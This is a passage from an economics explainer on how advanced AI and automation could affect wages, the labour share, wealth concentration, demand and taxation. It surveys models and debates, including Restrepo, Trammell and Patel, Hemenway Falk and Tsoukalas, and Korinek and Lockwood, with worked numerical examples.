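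They put more weight on how spending changes as people get richer. Restrepo assumes that if the economy did ten times as much of every kind of work, people would be ten times as well off. In practice, rising incomes shift spending towards health care, education and entertainment, and people tire of having more of some things. If people spent a fifth of their income on services that only a person could provide, up to a fifth of all income would go to the people providing them, however many machines there were. Whether the labour share vanishes therefore depends partly on what people would want to buy once they were richer.

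The competition assumption supports Restrepo's most reassuring result, that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AGI. Suppose 1,000 workers could produce $30,000 worth of goods an hour without AI, but the AGI economy paid them only $25,000. They could set up a zone without AI and produce the $30,000. The rest of the economy would lose only the $25,000 their work was worth there, so total output would rise. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the lower wage is impossible.

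That guarantee is weaker than it looks. The theorem's comparison economy has no computing power. Computers raise what many workers can earn today, so wages could fall from their present level without contradicting the theorem. The zone would also need land and energy, and Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for them. He replies that combined income from wages and land would still rise, which helps people who own land. The guarantee covers workers as a group, so many individuals could still lose.

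Thompson and colleagues are much less certain than Restrepo that workers would benefit, partly because pay has tended to fall when machines took over the expert part of a job. They also worry that shareholders of AGI companies could gain overwhelming political power, in which case people might not receive even the modest wage that competition would give them.

### From today's wages to the capped wage

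Restrepo describes two ways of reaching the AGI economy. In one, software can already do a job but computing power is too scarce to be worth using on it. Firms automate the job only once they have accumulated enough computing power, so total wages rise throughout and each worker's pay changes gradually. In the other, computing power is plentiful and firms automate a job as soon as the software works, so pay can drop suddenly.

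A group of workers' pay depends most on the last task left to them. While only bookkeepers can do the books, for example, they may temporarily earn far more than the cost of the computing that will one day replace them, because no substitute is available yet. When the software arrives, they have no other work to move to, and their wage drops at once to the cost of the computing. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two paths, because automating some jobs requires better software and automating others requires cheaper computing.

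Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled an economy in which machines take over a growing fraction of all tasks, and found a similar rise and fall in wages for workers as a whole. In the version with ten times as much capital as labour, where tasks depend strongly on one another, wages rise ever faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks, because people are scarce and a large amount of machinery depends on each remaining human task. From about 83%, wages fall by about 85%, because too many people are competing for too few tasks. The fall ends once machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, or about 91%. A unit of labour then earns the same as a unit of capital, and the capital share is ten times the labour share. Restrepo's formula gives the same labour share, since one human unit beside ten machine units is one eleventh of the total.

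If this is roughly right, rising wages during automation would not be evidence that wages were safe, because they would be highest just before they dropped.

### Wages can rise while the labour share falls

Pay in the example stays level while the labour share falls, but pay could also rise. In a second version of his model, Restrepo lets computers do scientific research too. Better technology makes both human and machine work more valuable, so wages grow with technology, while output grows with both technology and computing power. If ten times the computing power made technology ten times better, wages would rise about tenfold and output about a hundredfold. The labour share would still approach zero as computing power grew.

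*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models the joint effect of AI and an ageing population on the economy, and the same combination appears there. With the model's main settings, AI makes workers more productive overall, and pay rises more slowly than output. If AI were instead a perfect substitute for labour, output per worker would still rise but the wage would fall.

A fall in the labour share from 60% to 57% raises pay if output per hour rises by more than about 5.3%. David Autor and B. N. Kausik make the strongest claim in favour of a lower labour share in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). They proved that in a competitive economy the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. From estimates for 12 rich countries, they concluded that the labour share was above the wage-maximising level in every one. They estimated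 that in the United States a 1% fall in the share raises wages by 2.4%, and that the decline between 1954 and 2019 accounts for about 16% of the growth in real wages.

Autor and Kausik say that the result would reverse if labor's share of income fell because firms had gained market power or taken rents from workers. Firms would then be keeping more of the same output. If Acemoglu and Restrepo are right about automation since 1980, rents taken from workers account for some of the American decline. Autor and Kausik also acknowledge that an average does not show which workers lose.

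Their estimates also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. In the simplest version of their formula, a 1% rise in the labour share changes the wage by

1 − labour share × ln(capital per hour worked)

per cent. With $200 of capital per hour and a share of 62%, this comes to about −2.3, so a lower share means higher pay. But if a statistician counts the same capital in thousands of dollars, capital per hour is 0.2, the result is about +2, and a lower share means lower pay. The direction of a real effect cannot depend on the unit of account. The theorem stands, but the estimates are weak evidence that rich countries would gain from a smaller labour share.

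*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives the condition under which total labour income would fall toward zero as automation neared completion. Automation shrinks the set of tasks that need people. Meanwhile, better tools raise what people produce in the remaining tasks, and growth in the rest of the economy raises the value of those tasks. Labour income collapses if the rate of shrinkage exceeds the two gains combined. If human tasks shrank by 6% a year while the gains came to 4%, total labour income would fall by about 2% a year. If the gains came to 7%, it would keep growing even as the share of tasks needing people approached zero.

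A collapse in wages would also stop people from saving out of their pay, which is how most people without an inheritance acquire capital. People who owned nothing at that point would have no earnings to buy a stake in the machines, so who owned capital when wages collapsed would matter far more than who owns it now.

### Who would receive the capital share

Wealth in the United States is already very concentrated. The richest 1% of households held 31.7% of it in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026). CBS News reported that this was the highest share since records began in 1989, and that the top 1% owned about as much as the bottom 90% combined. Income is less concentrated. The highest-earning fifth of households received 52% of it in 2024 and the lowest-earning fifth received 3%, according to a central banker's speech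 published by the Bank for International Settlements.

The distribution of company shares matters more here, since companies would own most of the machines. The poorer half of American households held 1.1% of shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The richest 1% held $28.3 trillion of them in the third quarter of 2025, of which the richest 0.1% held $13.3 trillion. These figures exclude shares in workplace pension funds, which belong to a wider range of people.

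Suppose everyone in the earlier economy of 60 people earns $30 an hour, and the owners' income is divided the way Americans hold shares, with 1% going to the poorer half, 6% to the next 40% and 93% to the richest tenth.

| | 40 machine units | 240 machine units | 940 machine units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | $3,000 | $9,000 | $30,000 |
| Labour share | 60% | 20% | 6% |
| Income per hour, poorer half | $30.40 | $32.40 | $39.40 |
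| Income per hour, next 40% | $33.00 | $48.00 | $100.50 |
| Income per hour, richest tenth | $216 | $1,146 | $4,401 |
| Richest tenth's share of all income | 43% | 76% | 88% |

Nobody in the table becomes poorer. As the economy grows tenfold, the poorer half gain 30% and the richest tenth gain about twentyfold. If machines instead cut wages by a third, the poorer half's dividends would not quite make up for the loss, even with 940 machine units.

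### Why concentration could keep growing

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that ownership would also become more concentrated over time. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that, without strong redistribution or shocks such as wars, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but probably right about a future with full automation.

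Trammell and Patel use hammers to explain why accumulation by the rich limited itself in the past. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate more hammers, each one earns less. Workers become scarcer relative to tools, and their wages rise. Past a certain point, if all owners save more, their combined income falls. This helps explain why the capital share of income in rich countries mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily substitute for labour in the United States.

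If robots can use hammers as well as people can, the supply of hands is no longer a limit. Owners can add robots and hammers together, and the return on each need not fall. Their income keeps growing, and nothing automatically passes part of it to workers. Trammell and Patel's argument does not depend on people stopping work. It is enough that capital is abundant and every good has a machine-made version that buyers find an acceptable substitute. They accept that wages might even be very high.

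The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone's wealth consisted of the same mixture of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as the share of income going to capital approached 100%. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people own different assets, so income inequality could rise further. About half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house does not help build or run machines. Shares are claims on the companies that do this work, and their Gini coefficient is above 0.9.

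Inequality could stabilise at that high level if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, but Trammell and Patel expect neither. The rich have tended to save more, and large funds can hire better managers and enter investments that small savers can't. A fortune growing at 8% a year doubles relative to one growing at 5% about every 25 years. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has also grown, from 8% in 2000 to 19% today, and ordinary savers can rarely invest in them. Much of these companies' value lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge, which makes going public less attractive. Trammell and Patel concede that AI could narrow the gap by making it cheaper to value companies and to pool small savings.

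Trammell and Patel, like Bruenig, doubt that AI developers would keep most of the gains. They note that the profits from new technologies have mostly gone to people who owned things the technologies made more useful, such as the merchants whose goods the railways carried.

Full automation would also weaken two forces that have moved income towards people with little capital. Poor countries have grown by importing machines for workers who had few. If machines needed no workers, a poor country's labour would no longer attract machines, and countries' relative incomes would come to reflect how much capital each already has. Natural resources would help some poor countries, but resources earn only about 5% of world income. Young people now build wealth by saving from their wages. Without wages, a child's economic position would depend almost entirely on what the parents owned and how much of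 it they passed on.

### What the critics dispute

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that the capital share could rise a long way but doubts that it would reach 100%. He describes two ways it could. Machines could substitute for people so perfectly that people had no relative advantage in any task, or capital could go on growing forever while wages stayed positive. The second route requires new machines always to earn enough to cover their yearly loss in value and the return savers need to be willing to wait. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, a $100 server must earn $33 a year, however many servers there already are. If the return ever fell below that, people would stop adding machines. Albrecht thinks the capital share might then settle at 50%, 60% or even 80%, a possibility he says Trammell and Patel skip.

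Depreciation may limit accumulation less than this suggests. Most of the 30% is obsolescence, which Albrecht puts at 20–30% a year against perhaps 5% for physical wear, and old servers become obsolete because new ones are better value. Suppose a $100 server earns $30 a year, which is too little to justify buying it. A year later the same computing power costs $75. If it still earns $30, the return is 40%, and the investment is worthwhile. If progress stopped, so would obsolescence, and the required return would fall to about 8%. But accumulation could halt if an extra unit of computing power produced less, for example because land or energy ran short. Albrecht mentions this too, and Thompson and colleagues raised the same limit against Restrepo.

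The difference between an 80% and a 100% capital share matters a lot to workers, because it determines whether wages remain a serious source of income. It matters less for inequality, since the richest tenth in the example already receive 76% of all income with 240 machine units, the number that gives Albrecht's 80%.

Other critics think Trammell and Patel's future is too orderly. In *Dos Capital*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that their conclusion follows from their assumptions but objects to assumptions they leave unstated, above all that people would remain the main owners of capital and that governments would keep respecting unlimited property claims. If AI systems could own property and were the best investors, they would end up with most of it. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, expects the human share of capital to go to zero. On this view, even the rich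 might lose their fortunes, and buying shares now would be poor protection against losing a wage.

Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality would be the main problem in a world so rich. He would happily live on a very large income while others owned galaxies, provided that the political order was stable, but he worries that great wealth turns into power. People with no capital and no saleable labour would need an income from the state or charity, or they would die. He thinks the cost would be tiny relative to total wealth, so their support would depend on whether the owners, or whoever governed them, were willing to pay.

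According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tom Holden argues that the inequality that matters is in what people consume. An owner who reinvests all their profit in more machines lives no better than someone who reinvests nothing and spends the same amount on living. By that measure, the last column of the table may overstate the gap between the richest tenth and everyone else. But if owners consume little of their income, most of the economy's output goes into building machines or remains unsold.

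## Who would buy what the machines produce

With 940 machine units, the 60-person economy makes $30,000 worth of goods an hour, and the 54 people outside the richest tenth receive about $3,600 of that. A common objection to the pessimistic argument is that such an economy could not last, because most customers live on wages and owners who stopped paying wages would soon have almost nobody to sell to.

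Martin Ford made this objection in his 2009 book *The Lights in the Tunnel* and again in a reply to the economist Paul Krugman, who had imagined a society that grew ever richer while the robots' owners took all the gains (Ford (2013), *Why the Robot Revolution May Turn Out Worse than you Think*). Ford argued that only people and governments buy things for their own use, while businesses buy things in order to produce something else. A car maker pays for steel and robots because somebody will eventually buy the car. Robots don't buy cars, so if too few people could afford them, the company would switch its robots off. He concluded that governments would have to tax the robots' owners and redistribute the money, perhaps as a guaranteed minimum income. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, asks people in the AI industry who will buy their products once AI has destroyed millions of jobs,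 and reports that they have no answer (Reich (2026), *Who’s Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*).

The objection also circulates as an anecdote in which Henry Ford II shows the union leader Walter Reuther round an automated factory in the 1960s and asks how he will get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther asks in reply how Ford will get them to buy cars. O'Toole (2014), in *Quote in the News*, found that Reuther told such a story, but set it in the early 1950s and attributed the question about dues to an unnamed company official. The earliest trace O'Toole found is from November 1954, in connection with an automation conference that Reuther's union held in Detroit. The union published the conference report, with an introduction by Reuther, as *Automation* (UAW-CIO, 1955).

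Reuther's reply is a better argument against car makers as a group than against any one of them. A company that replaces a $60,000-a-year worker saves most of that every year. It loses the profit on the cars the worker would have bought from it, perhaps one every ten years.

### Why competing firms would not protect their customers

Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas built a model around this gap between what a firm saves and what it loses (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), *The AI Layoff Trap*). An industry consists of identical firms that share its sales equally, and each decides what share of its jobs to give to AI. With a worker's wage set to 1, their illustrative figures are as follows:

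- AI does a job for 0.30, so each automated job saves the firm 0.70.
- A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost wage through a new job, transfers or other sources, and loses the remaining 0.70.
- Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each automated job costs the industry 0.35 in sales.

A firm with nine rivals keeps the whole saving of 0.70 and bears a tenth of the lost sales, or 0.035. It still has to pay to fit the AI to each job, and some jobs are harder than others. If the model's friction term, k, is 1, this cost rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to a full wage for the hardest. Each firm automates until the next job would cost more to convert than the firm would gain, which gives

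share of jobs automated = 0.70 − 0.35 ÷ number of firms.

| Firms in the industry | Jobs automated | Extra profit per original job | Workers' income per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody automates | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| One, or all acting together | 35% | 0.061 | 0.755 |
| Two | 52.5% | 0.046 | 0.633 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 0.51 |

Each of many competing firms automates 70% of its jobs, although automating 35% would maximise their joint profit. For every 100 original jobs, the firms save 49 in wages, spend 24.5 on installing the AI and lose 24.5 in sales. Their profit is unchanged, while workers lose almost half their income. An agreement to stop at 35% would raise every firm's profit, but each firm would do better by breaking it. Foreseeing this outcome does not prevent it, because a firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do.

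Better AI widens the gap in this model. If a machine also produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm automates further in the hope of taking customers from its rivals, but because all of them do so, none gains any.

The model supports Ford less than it seems to. Owners as a group stand to lose most when machines are only slightly cheaper than workers. If AI cost 0.80 of a wage to run and nothing to install, each automated job would save 0.20 and cost the industry 0.35 in sales, so full automation would leave the owners worse off by 0.15 per job. If AI were also free to run, they would save a full wage on each job and at least break even, because the industry cannot lose more than a full wage in sales for each displaced worker.

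In the model, each firm makes as much as before, and the price falls until customers have bought everything. Lower prices help anyone who still has money, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's measure of welfare counts only wages and profits, not what buyers gain. The 35% in the table is also the rate a monopolist would choose, so some of what they call excessive automation results from ordinary price competition.

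Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits during mass layoffs, a combination that would be hard to explain without their theory. They acknowledge that displacement has not yet reached the scale this would require. In recent US figures, profits have grown quickly while workers have kept their jobs.

### A tax on automation

As a remedy, they recommend a tax on each automated job, equal to the sales that automating it takes from the firm's rivals. With many firms, the tax is 0.35 and cuts automation from 70% to 35%. A tax on profits would not reduce automation, because the automation rate that gives a firm the most profit before the tax also gives it the most after.

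The government could pay the tax revenue to displaced workers. They would then spend more, each automated job would cost the industry fewer sales, and the tax could be lower. With the same figures, the tax settles at about 0.23 per automated job, and 47% of jobs are automated. According to the paper, the tax would probably shrink further if retraining helped people into new work. The model covers a single closed industry, however, and the paper acknowledges that a country acting alone might push automation abroad. Tax officials would also need to know how many jobs each firm had automated, which is easier to establish when a firm replaces existing staff than when a new firm never hires any.

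### The dispute over basic income

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas list basic income among the policies that cannot eliminate excess automation. In their model, basic income adds a fixed amount to spending. Each firm's sales rise by the same amount however many jobs it automates, so the payments do not change how many it chooses to automate.

Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, objects in Forward Future that this conclusion follows directly from the assumption. The 30% of lost income that displaced workers recover already includes transfers, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow severance pay and wage insurance to raise that share. Santens asks why a basic income should not raise it too. He adds that a secure income would let people retrain or wait for a good job, which would also help them recover more of their pay.

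The reason for this modelling choice is that people in work also receive a basic income, so the payment does not reduce what a worker loses with the job. Someone with a wage of 1 and a basic income of 0.20 has 1.20 in work and 0.50 after displacement, still a loss of 0.70.

But that reasoning leaves out who pays for the basic income. Suppose the government funds it with a 20% tax on earnings, and displaced workers earn 30% of their old wage in new jobs. Before displacement, a person with a wage of 1 keeps 0.80 after tax and receives 0.20, for a total of 1. After displacement, the same person keeps 0.24 and receives 0.20, for a total of 0.44. The loss is 0.56, and each automated job costs the industry 0.28 in sales instead of 0.35. As jobs disappeared, the tax would raise less, and the government would need other revenue. So a basic income can raise the share of income recovered even if nobody's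 behaviour changes, as Santens says.

The basic income would not slow automation, though. A firm among many would still automate 70% of jobs, and a firm with one rival would automate 56% instead of 52.5%, because automating would lose it fewer sales. Automation would do less harm, so the rate most profitable for firms jointly would rise from 35% to 42%, narrowing the gap between that rate and the rates firms choose.

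Much of the dispute is therefore about aims. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want to stop firms automating beyond the point that is best for them as a group. Santens wants automation to proceed as fast as it safely can and the proceeds to go to everyone. They agree on more than the paper's abstract suggests. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call basic income a complement to their tax and warn against applying their result to every design of basic income. Santens also supports an automation tax, but in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax* (2026) he proposes letting firms share the gains instead of paying it, by giving staff a four-day week at full pay, cutting prices or paying a dividend to displaced workers.

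### What owners could buy from one another

The main version of the model assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit in the industry, but an extension relaxes this assumption. If installing the AI is free, the owners' spending makes up for all the lost sales once they spend half of their profit on the industry's products, the same share of their income that workers spend there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that owners would spend enough, since rich people save a larger share of their income.

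A simple piece of accounting shows what owners need in order to sell everything. Leave out government and foreign trade. All income is either wages or profits, and all output goes to workers' consumption, owners' consumption or investment, meaning new machines and buildings. So

wages + profits = workers' consumption + owners' consumption + investment.

If workers spend exactly what they earn, wages and workers' consumption cancel, leaving

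profits = owners' consumption + investment.

This is the profit equation of the Polish economist Michał Kalecki. Focardi (2018), in *Do capitalists still need consumers?*, credits Karl Marx with the underlying observation that workers who do not borrow cannot spend more than they receive, so owners as a group cannot make a money profit by selling to them. Focardi uses this observation to explain why owners can gain from cutting wages. He thinks sales have held up in recent decades because wage earners borrowed to keep consuming, and he doubts that this can last.

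By this accounting, owners can do without workers as customers as long as they buy enough from one another. In the 60-person economy, they could receive their full $28,200 an hour by consuming $8,200 worth of goods and investing $20,000. If they consumed the same amount but invested only $10,000, their profits would fall to $18,200, and $10,000 worth of goods an hour would go unsold or unmade.

Ford would reply that investment has to lead to a consumer eventually. He is right about steel, which counts only as part of the car, but national statistics count a new robot as a final purchase in the year a firm buys it. Owners could in principle keep buying robots to build more robots indefinitely. A reader commenting on Ford's post made much the same point, describing robots that mine, manufacture and build other robots with hardly any human input. The owners would need a reason to want this,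 such as power, a vast project or the satisfaction of a growing fortune. The owners that Trammell and Patel describe, who save most of a rising income and put it into machines, would create much of this demand for machines. In an interview with Patel, Trammell and the economist Alex Imas discussed why a collapse in demand is unlikely and what would follow if some people valued accumulating wealth for its own sake.

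The form that owners' wealth takes affects how much work it creates. An owner who wants more data centres has to pay for people or machines to build them, but one who wants more cash or existing land creates no such work. Reich cites about $3.2 trillion of AI deals in the first half of 2026. Many were takeovers, which transfer existing companies to new owners and do not in themselves create demand for what machines produce.

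Evidence on how much owners consume is mixed. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, estimates that an extra dollar of profit from AI adds only about 1.6 cents to consumption. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, judges that high share prices have so far done more than AI investment to support US spending. Shareholders can spend a small fraction of a very large gain and still buy a lot. But Bivens points out that this support is fragile because share prices can fall quickly.

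### A slump or a lasting collapse

Owners may want to buy enough of what the machines produce in the long run, but still buy too little during the transition. Imas describes an extreme case where automation moves income from workers, who would spend it, to rich owners who already have as much as they want of most products (*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*). *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg 2026) describes a widely read scenario of this kind, set in 2028, that the firm Citrini Research published in February 2026. "Ghost GDP" is output that appears in national statistics but does not reach ordinary people as income to spend. Imas takes such scenarios very seriously, although he has become more optimistic (Lichtenberg 2026).

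Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, worked out when automation would cause a slump. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while owners save more of their income as they get richer. Automation in the model raises the capital share from 40% to 43% and lets the economy produce 10% more.

Whether it does so depends on the central bank. If the bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged, spending falls and firms see no reason to invest more. The model implies that output settles at 40/43 of its old level, about 7% lower, even though the economy could now produce more. Workers get a smaller share of a smaller total, so their consumption falls by about 12%, while the owners' consumption stays the same.

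If the bank instead keeps everyone employed, investment leads a boom. Workers' consumption still drops at first, because their share falls before the new machines are in place. It later rises above its starting point, because 57% of an output 10% larger is about 4.5% more than 60% of the old output.

Keeping everyone in work would be hard. Firms need fewer people at the old pay, so full employment requires lower pay after inflation, and since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise. Later, workers might spend so little that full employment would require an interest rate below zero, which central banks can hardly deliver. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which would make workers cheaper to hire without reducing their take-home pay. They do not predict a slump. In their mild scenario, the labour share falls by three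 percentage points, whereas the pessimistic argument expects nearly all of it to disappear.

Under these conditions a slump could last for years, but it would come from unspent income, which a government can redirect to people who will spend it. Suppose owners in the 60-person economy leave $1,000 an hour unspent, and machines that could make $1,000 worth of goods an hour sit idle. If the government taxes the $1,000 and gives it to such people, they get goods that nobody would otherwise have made. The owners' sales rise by $1,000, which covers their tax, so the transfer costs them only the expense of running the machines.

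If the machines were already running at full capacity, the owners would give up $1,000 worth of goods or new machines to make the same transfer. The missing-customers objection therefore gives owners a selfish reason to support transfers only while there is spare capacity. A collapse would be permanent only if owners refused to consume or invest even when borrowing was almost free, and governments left the machines idle year after year.

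Consumption can also fall when there is no shortage of customers. In Bayraktar's model, prices adjust and everything sells, but in a pessimistic scenario automation roughly halves total consumption, because machines become obsolete faster, workers slip into lower-skilled jobs and much of the profit goes abroad. In a more favourable scenario, total consumption rises by 18% but falls by 17% among low-skilled households with little wealth. These results depend heavily on assumptions that nobody has measured. With the same amount of automation as in the pessimistic scenario, total consumption nearly doubles if AI is assumed to help people move into skilled jobs.

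### What would be cheap and what would stay scarce

In a slump, people who lost their jobs would buy less of everything, including things that idle machines could make cheaply, and many shops would close. An economy run for its owners would sell all its output, and ordinary goods would be abundant but would make up a small part of production. In the 60-person economy, the poorer nine tenths can buy about twice as much when there are 940 machine units as when there are 40, but their share of all income falls to 12%. Supermarkets there could keep growing while a rising share of the economy went to building data centres and serving the rich.

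The goods and services most likely to become cheap are those that machines can supply in any quantity and whose cost today is mainly labour, such as software, clothes, deliveries and, eventually, haircuts. Materials, energy and computing power would still cost something. ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes basic income, argues in *UBI* (2026) that if AI could do all the work, a car might cost $50 and a haircut 10 cents, and people could live quite well on 10 or 20 hours of work a year.

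Those prices would also limit what people could earn. If a machine cuts hair for 10 cents, a barber who does two haircuts an hour can earn about 20 cents an hour, or $4 for 20 hours of work a year. That would buy 40 haircuts, but saving for the car would take more than 12 years. ITIF's conclusion holds only if people can earn much more per hour than this barber, by doing work that machines cannot do or that customers want a person to do.

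Some things would stay scarce however many machines there were:

- **Land.** Machines can put up more buildings, but they cannot add space in the centre of Paris. Rich households, data centres and solar farms might all want more land than they use now.
- **Status.** Only one person can own a particular painting or have the best seat at a concert. Richer buyers would push up the prices of such things, and the money would mostly go to other owners.
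- **Human attention.** A person has only so many hours in which to teach, listen, perform or cook for somebody.

Only the last of these directly pays people for their time. If the richest six people in the 60-person economy spent a tenth of their income on services they wanted from a person, they would pay about $2,640 an hour in total. Divided among the other 54, that would be about $49 each, more than the $30 their ordinary work is worth. If Restrepo is right to assume that enough computing power can make up for the lack of human contact, most of this demand would disappear. Santens expects demand to come from ordinary people as well, because those with a secure income could choose live music over a recording and pay extra for things made by hand. He does not estimate how much they would spend.

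Land could matter most to people with little money. Suppose a tenant spends $40,000 a year, of which $8,000 is in effect rent for the land under the home. If machines cut the cost of everything else by 90%, the same standard of living would cost $11,200. If richer buyers then doubled the price of land, it would cost $19,200, five sixths of it for land. Someone who owned their home outright would need only $3,200 in either case, so cheap goods would help homeowners much more than tenants.

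A tenant with $10,000 in savings and no income could live on the savings for three months at today's prices, or for nearly eleven months at the lower prices if land did not become more expensive. A tenant with neither savings nor income could buy nothing at either set of prices, but supporting them would cost $11,200 a year instead of $40,000.

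## Taxes and payments in place of wages

A government could pay the tenant the necessary income, whether $11,200 or $40,000 a year, as long as it had enough to tax. A state budget distributes income through rules about what the government taxes, whom it pays and what people must do to qualify, and most of these rules now refer to wages. In the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, personal income taxes bring in about a quarter of tax revenue and social security contributions about another quarter, according to ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*. Most of this money comes out of wages, though owners pay part of the income tax. If wages shrank relative to the economy, revenue would shrink too, just as more people came to depend on the state.

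### What wage taxes could still raise

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, worked out the most that wage taxes could raise as automation proceeds. (Anton Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the paper.) Their result is

largest wage-tax revenue ÷ output = labour share ÷ (1 + e × labour share),

where e is the percentage by which people cut their hours when take-home pay falls by 1%. If e is 0.5, the 60-person economy could raise 46% of output from wage taxes with 40 machine units, 18% with 240 and 6% with 940. American governments now collect about 25% of GDP in taxes of all kinds. On these assumptions, wage taxes alone could not match that once the labour share fell below about 29%, even at the rate that raises the most money, which would be seven eighths of pay.

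ITIF thinks such worries are overdone. In its model, a labour share that started at 57% would have to fall to 52% in a single year before tax revenue dropped below the previous year's. For revenue to keep weakening over a decade, the share would have to fall to roughly 21%, which ITIF considers too extreme a basis for policy. The two calculations are compatible because ITIF measures revenue in dollars, which a growing economy can hold up, while Korinek and Lockwood measure it as a share of output. They disagree over how far automation will go, and the 60-person economy reaches a labour share close to 21% with only 240 machine units.

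### Taxing what people buy

In the post-labour stage, one of two that Korinek and Lockwood describe, people earn little from work but still buy most of what the economy produces. The main tax would then be on consumption, such as a sales tax or value-added tax.

They prefer it to a tax on interest and profits because it does not discourage saving. Suppose a 25% sales tax applies to everything. Someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods. If they save the money for 30 years at 5% interest, they have $432 and can buy $346 worth. The tax takes a fifth of their money however long they wait. A 20% tax on interest would cut their return to 4% a year, leaving them with 25% less after 30 years than if interest were untaxed, and 44% less after 60.

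A steady consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off levy on the wealth people already have. Once wages are gone, only the levy on wealth remains. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government could then raise the rate almost without limit, divide the proceeds equally and bring everyone close to the same level of consumption without slowing growth. They do not expect this in practice, because high rates would push people towards the black market or towards doing things at home that they would otherwise buy. Where such problems limit the consumption tax, Korinek and Lockwood would add some tax on ordinary returns to capital, accepting slower growth for a fairer distribution.

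Replacing all current US tax revenue with a consumption tax would take a rate of about 37.5%, which is high by American standards. But the economist Matthew Weinzierl, in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), points out that the tax itself is familiar, because most rich countries already have value-added taxes, and tax breaks for saving make the American income tax work much like a consumption tax for most households.

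### Excess returns, and machines as inputs

Korinek and Lockwood would also tax excess returns, meaning profit beyond what was needed to attract the investment. The $100 server in Albrecht's example has to earn $33 a year to be worth buying. If weak competition lets its owner charge $50 a year, the government can take nearly all of the extra $17 and somebody will still buy the server, but if it takes even a few dollars of the $33, nobody will buy the next one. Land is the textbook case, because a site in central Paris will still exist however heavily it is taxed.

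Separating the $17 from the $33 is difficult. One method is a cash-flow tax. At a rate of 40%, the government refunds $40 of the server's price up front and then takes 40% of everything it earns. The owner puts up 60% of the money and gets 60% of the earnings, so the tax does not change the rate of return, and the government gains only if the server earns more than the return needed to justify buying it. The refunds have to go to firms that lose money too, which is politically awkward. A high profit may also be a reward for risk. If one AI start-up in ten succeeds and the government takes all of the winner's surplus, investors will not fund any of them. And if Bruenig is right that competition will keep AI developers' margins thin, they will have little excess return to tax.

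Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI bought for final use, such as a household's chatbot subscription or robot cleaner, like any other purchase. They would not tax AI used as an input, such as the robots a hotel uses to clean its rooms. They base this on a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. A tax on the hotel's robots may lead the hotel to clean the same rooms in a more expensive way, which wastes resources that the government could have taxed when the guest paid the bill.

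The hotel example shows when that reasoning fails. When a robot costing $20 an hour replaces a cleaner who earns $23 and whose next-best job pays $16, the economy loses $4 an hour. A $4 tax on the robot would prevent that loss by keeping her in the hotel job. If her next-best job also paid $23, the same tax would waste $3 an hour. Korinek and Lockwood's model rules out the $4 loss because it assumes competitive wages, which contain no worker rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates suggest that such losses have been common.

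A robot tax can also raise pay without collecting any money. If each cleaner bargains alone and the robot costs $20, the wage is $18. A $4 tax raises the robot's cost to $24 and the wage to $20. The hotel never rents the robot, so it never pays the tax.

### The case for robot and token taxes

The usual argument for taxing machines is that governments already tax workers. An American employer pays 7.65% in payroll tax on top of most wages, so a cleaner on $23 an hour costs the hotel $24.76. A robot that costs $24 an hour is therefore cheaper than the cleaner, but would not be without the tax. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has said that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" and wants a tax on robots and AI (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The economist Erik Brynjolfsson agrees that the tax system favors machines but would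 rather correct the imbalance than tax computing, according to PYMNTS. That could mean lowering payroll taxes or ending the rule that lets firms deduct the full cost of equipment at once, as Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed (Tax Foundation opposes his plan). Korinek and Lockwood note that when firms can also deduct interest, the tax on a machine bought with borrowed money can fall below zero and become a subsidy.

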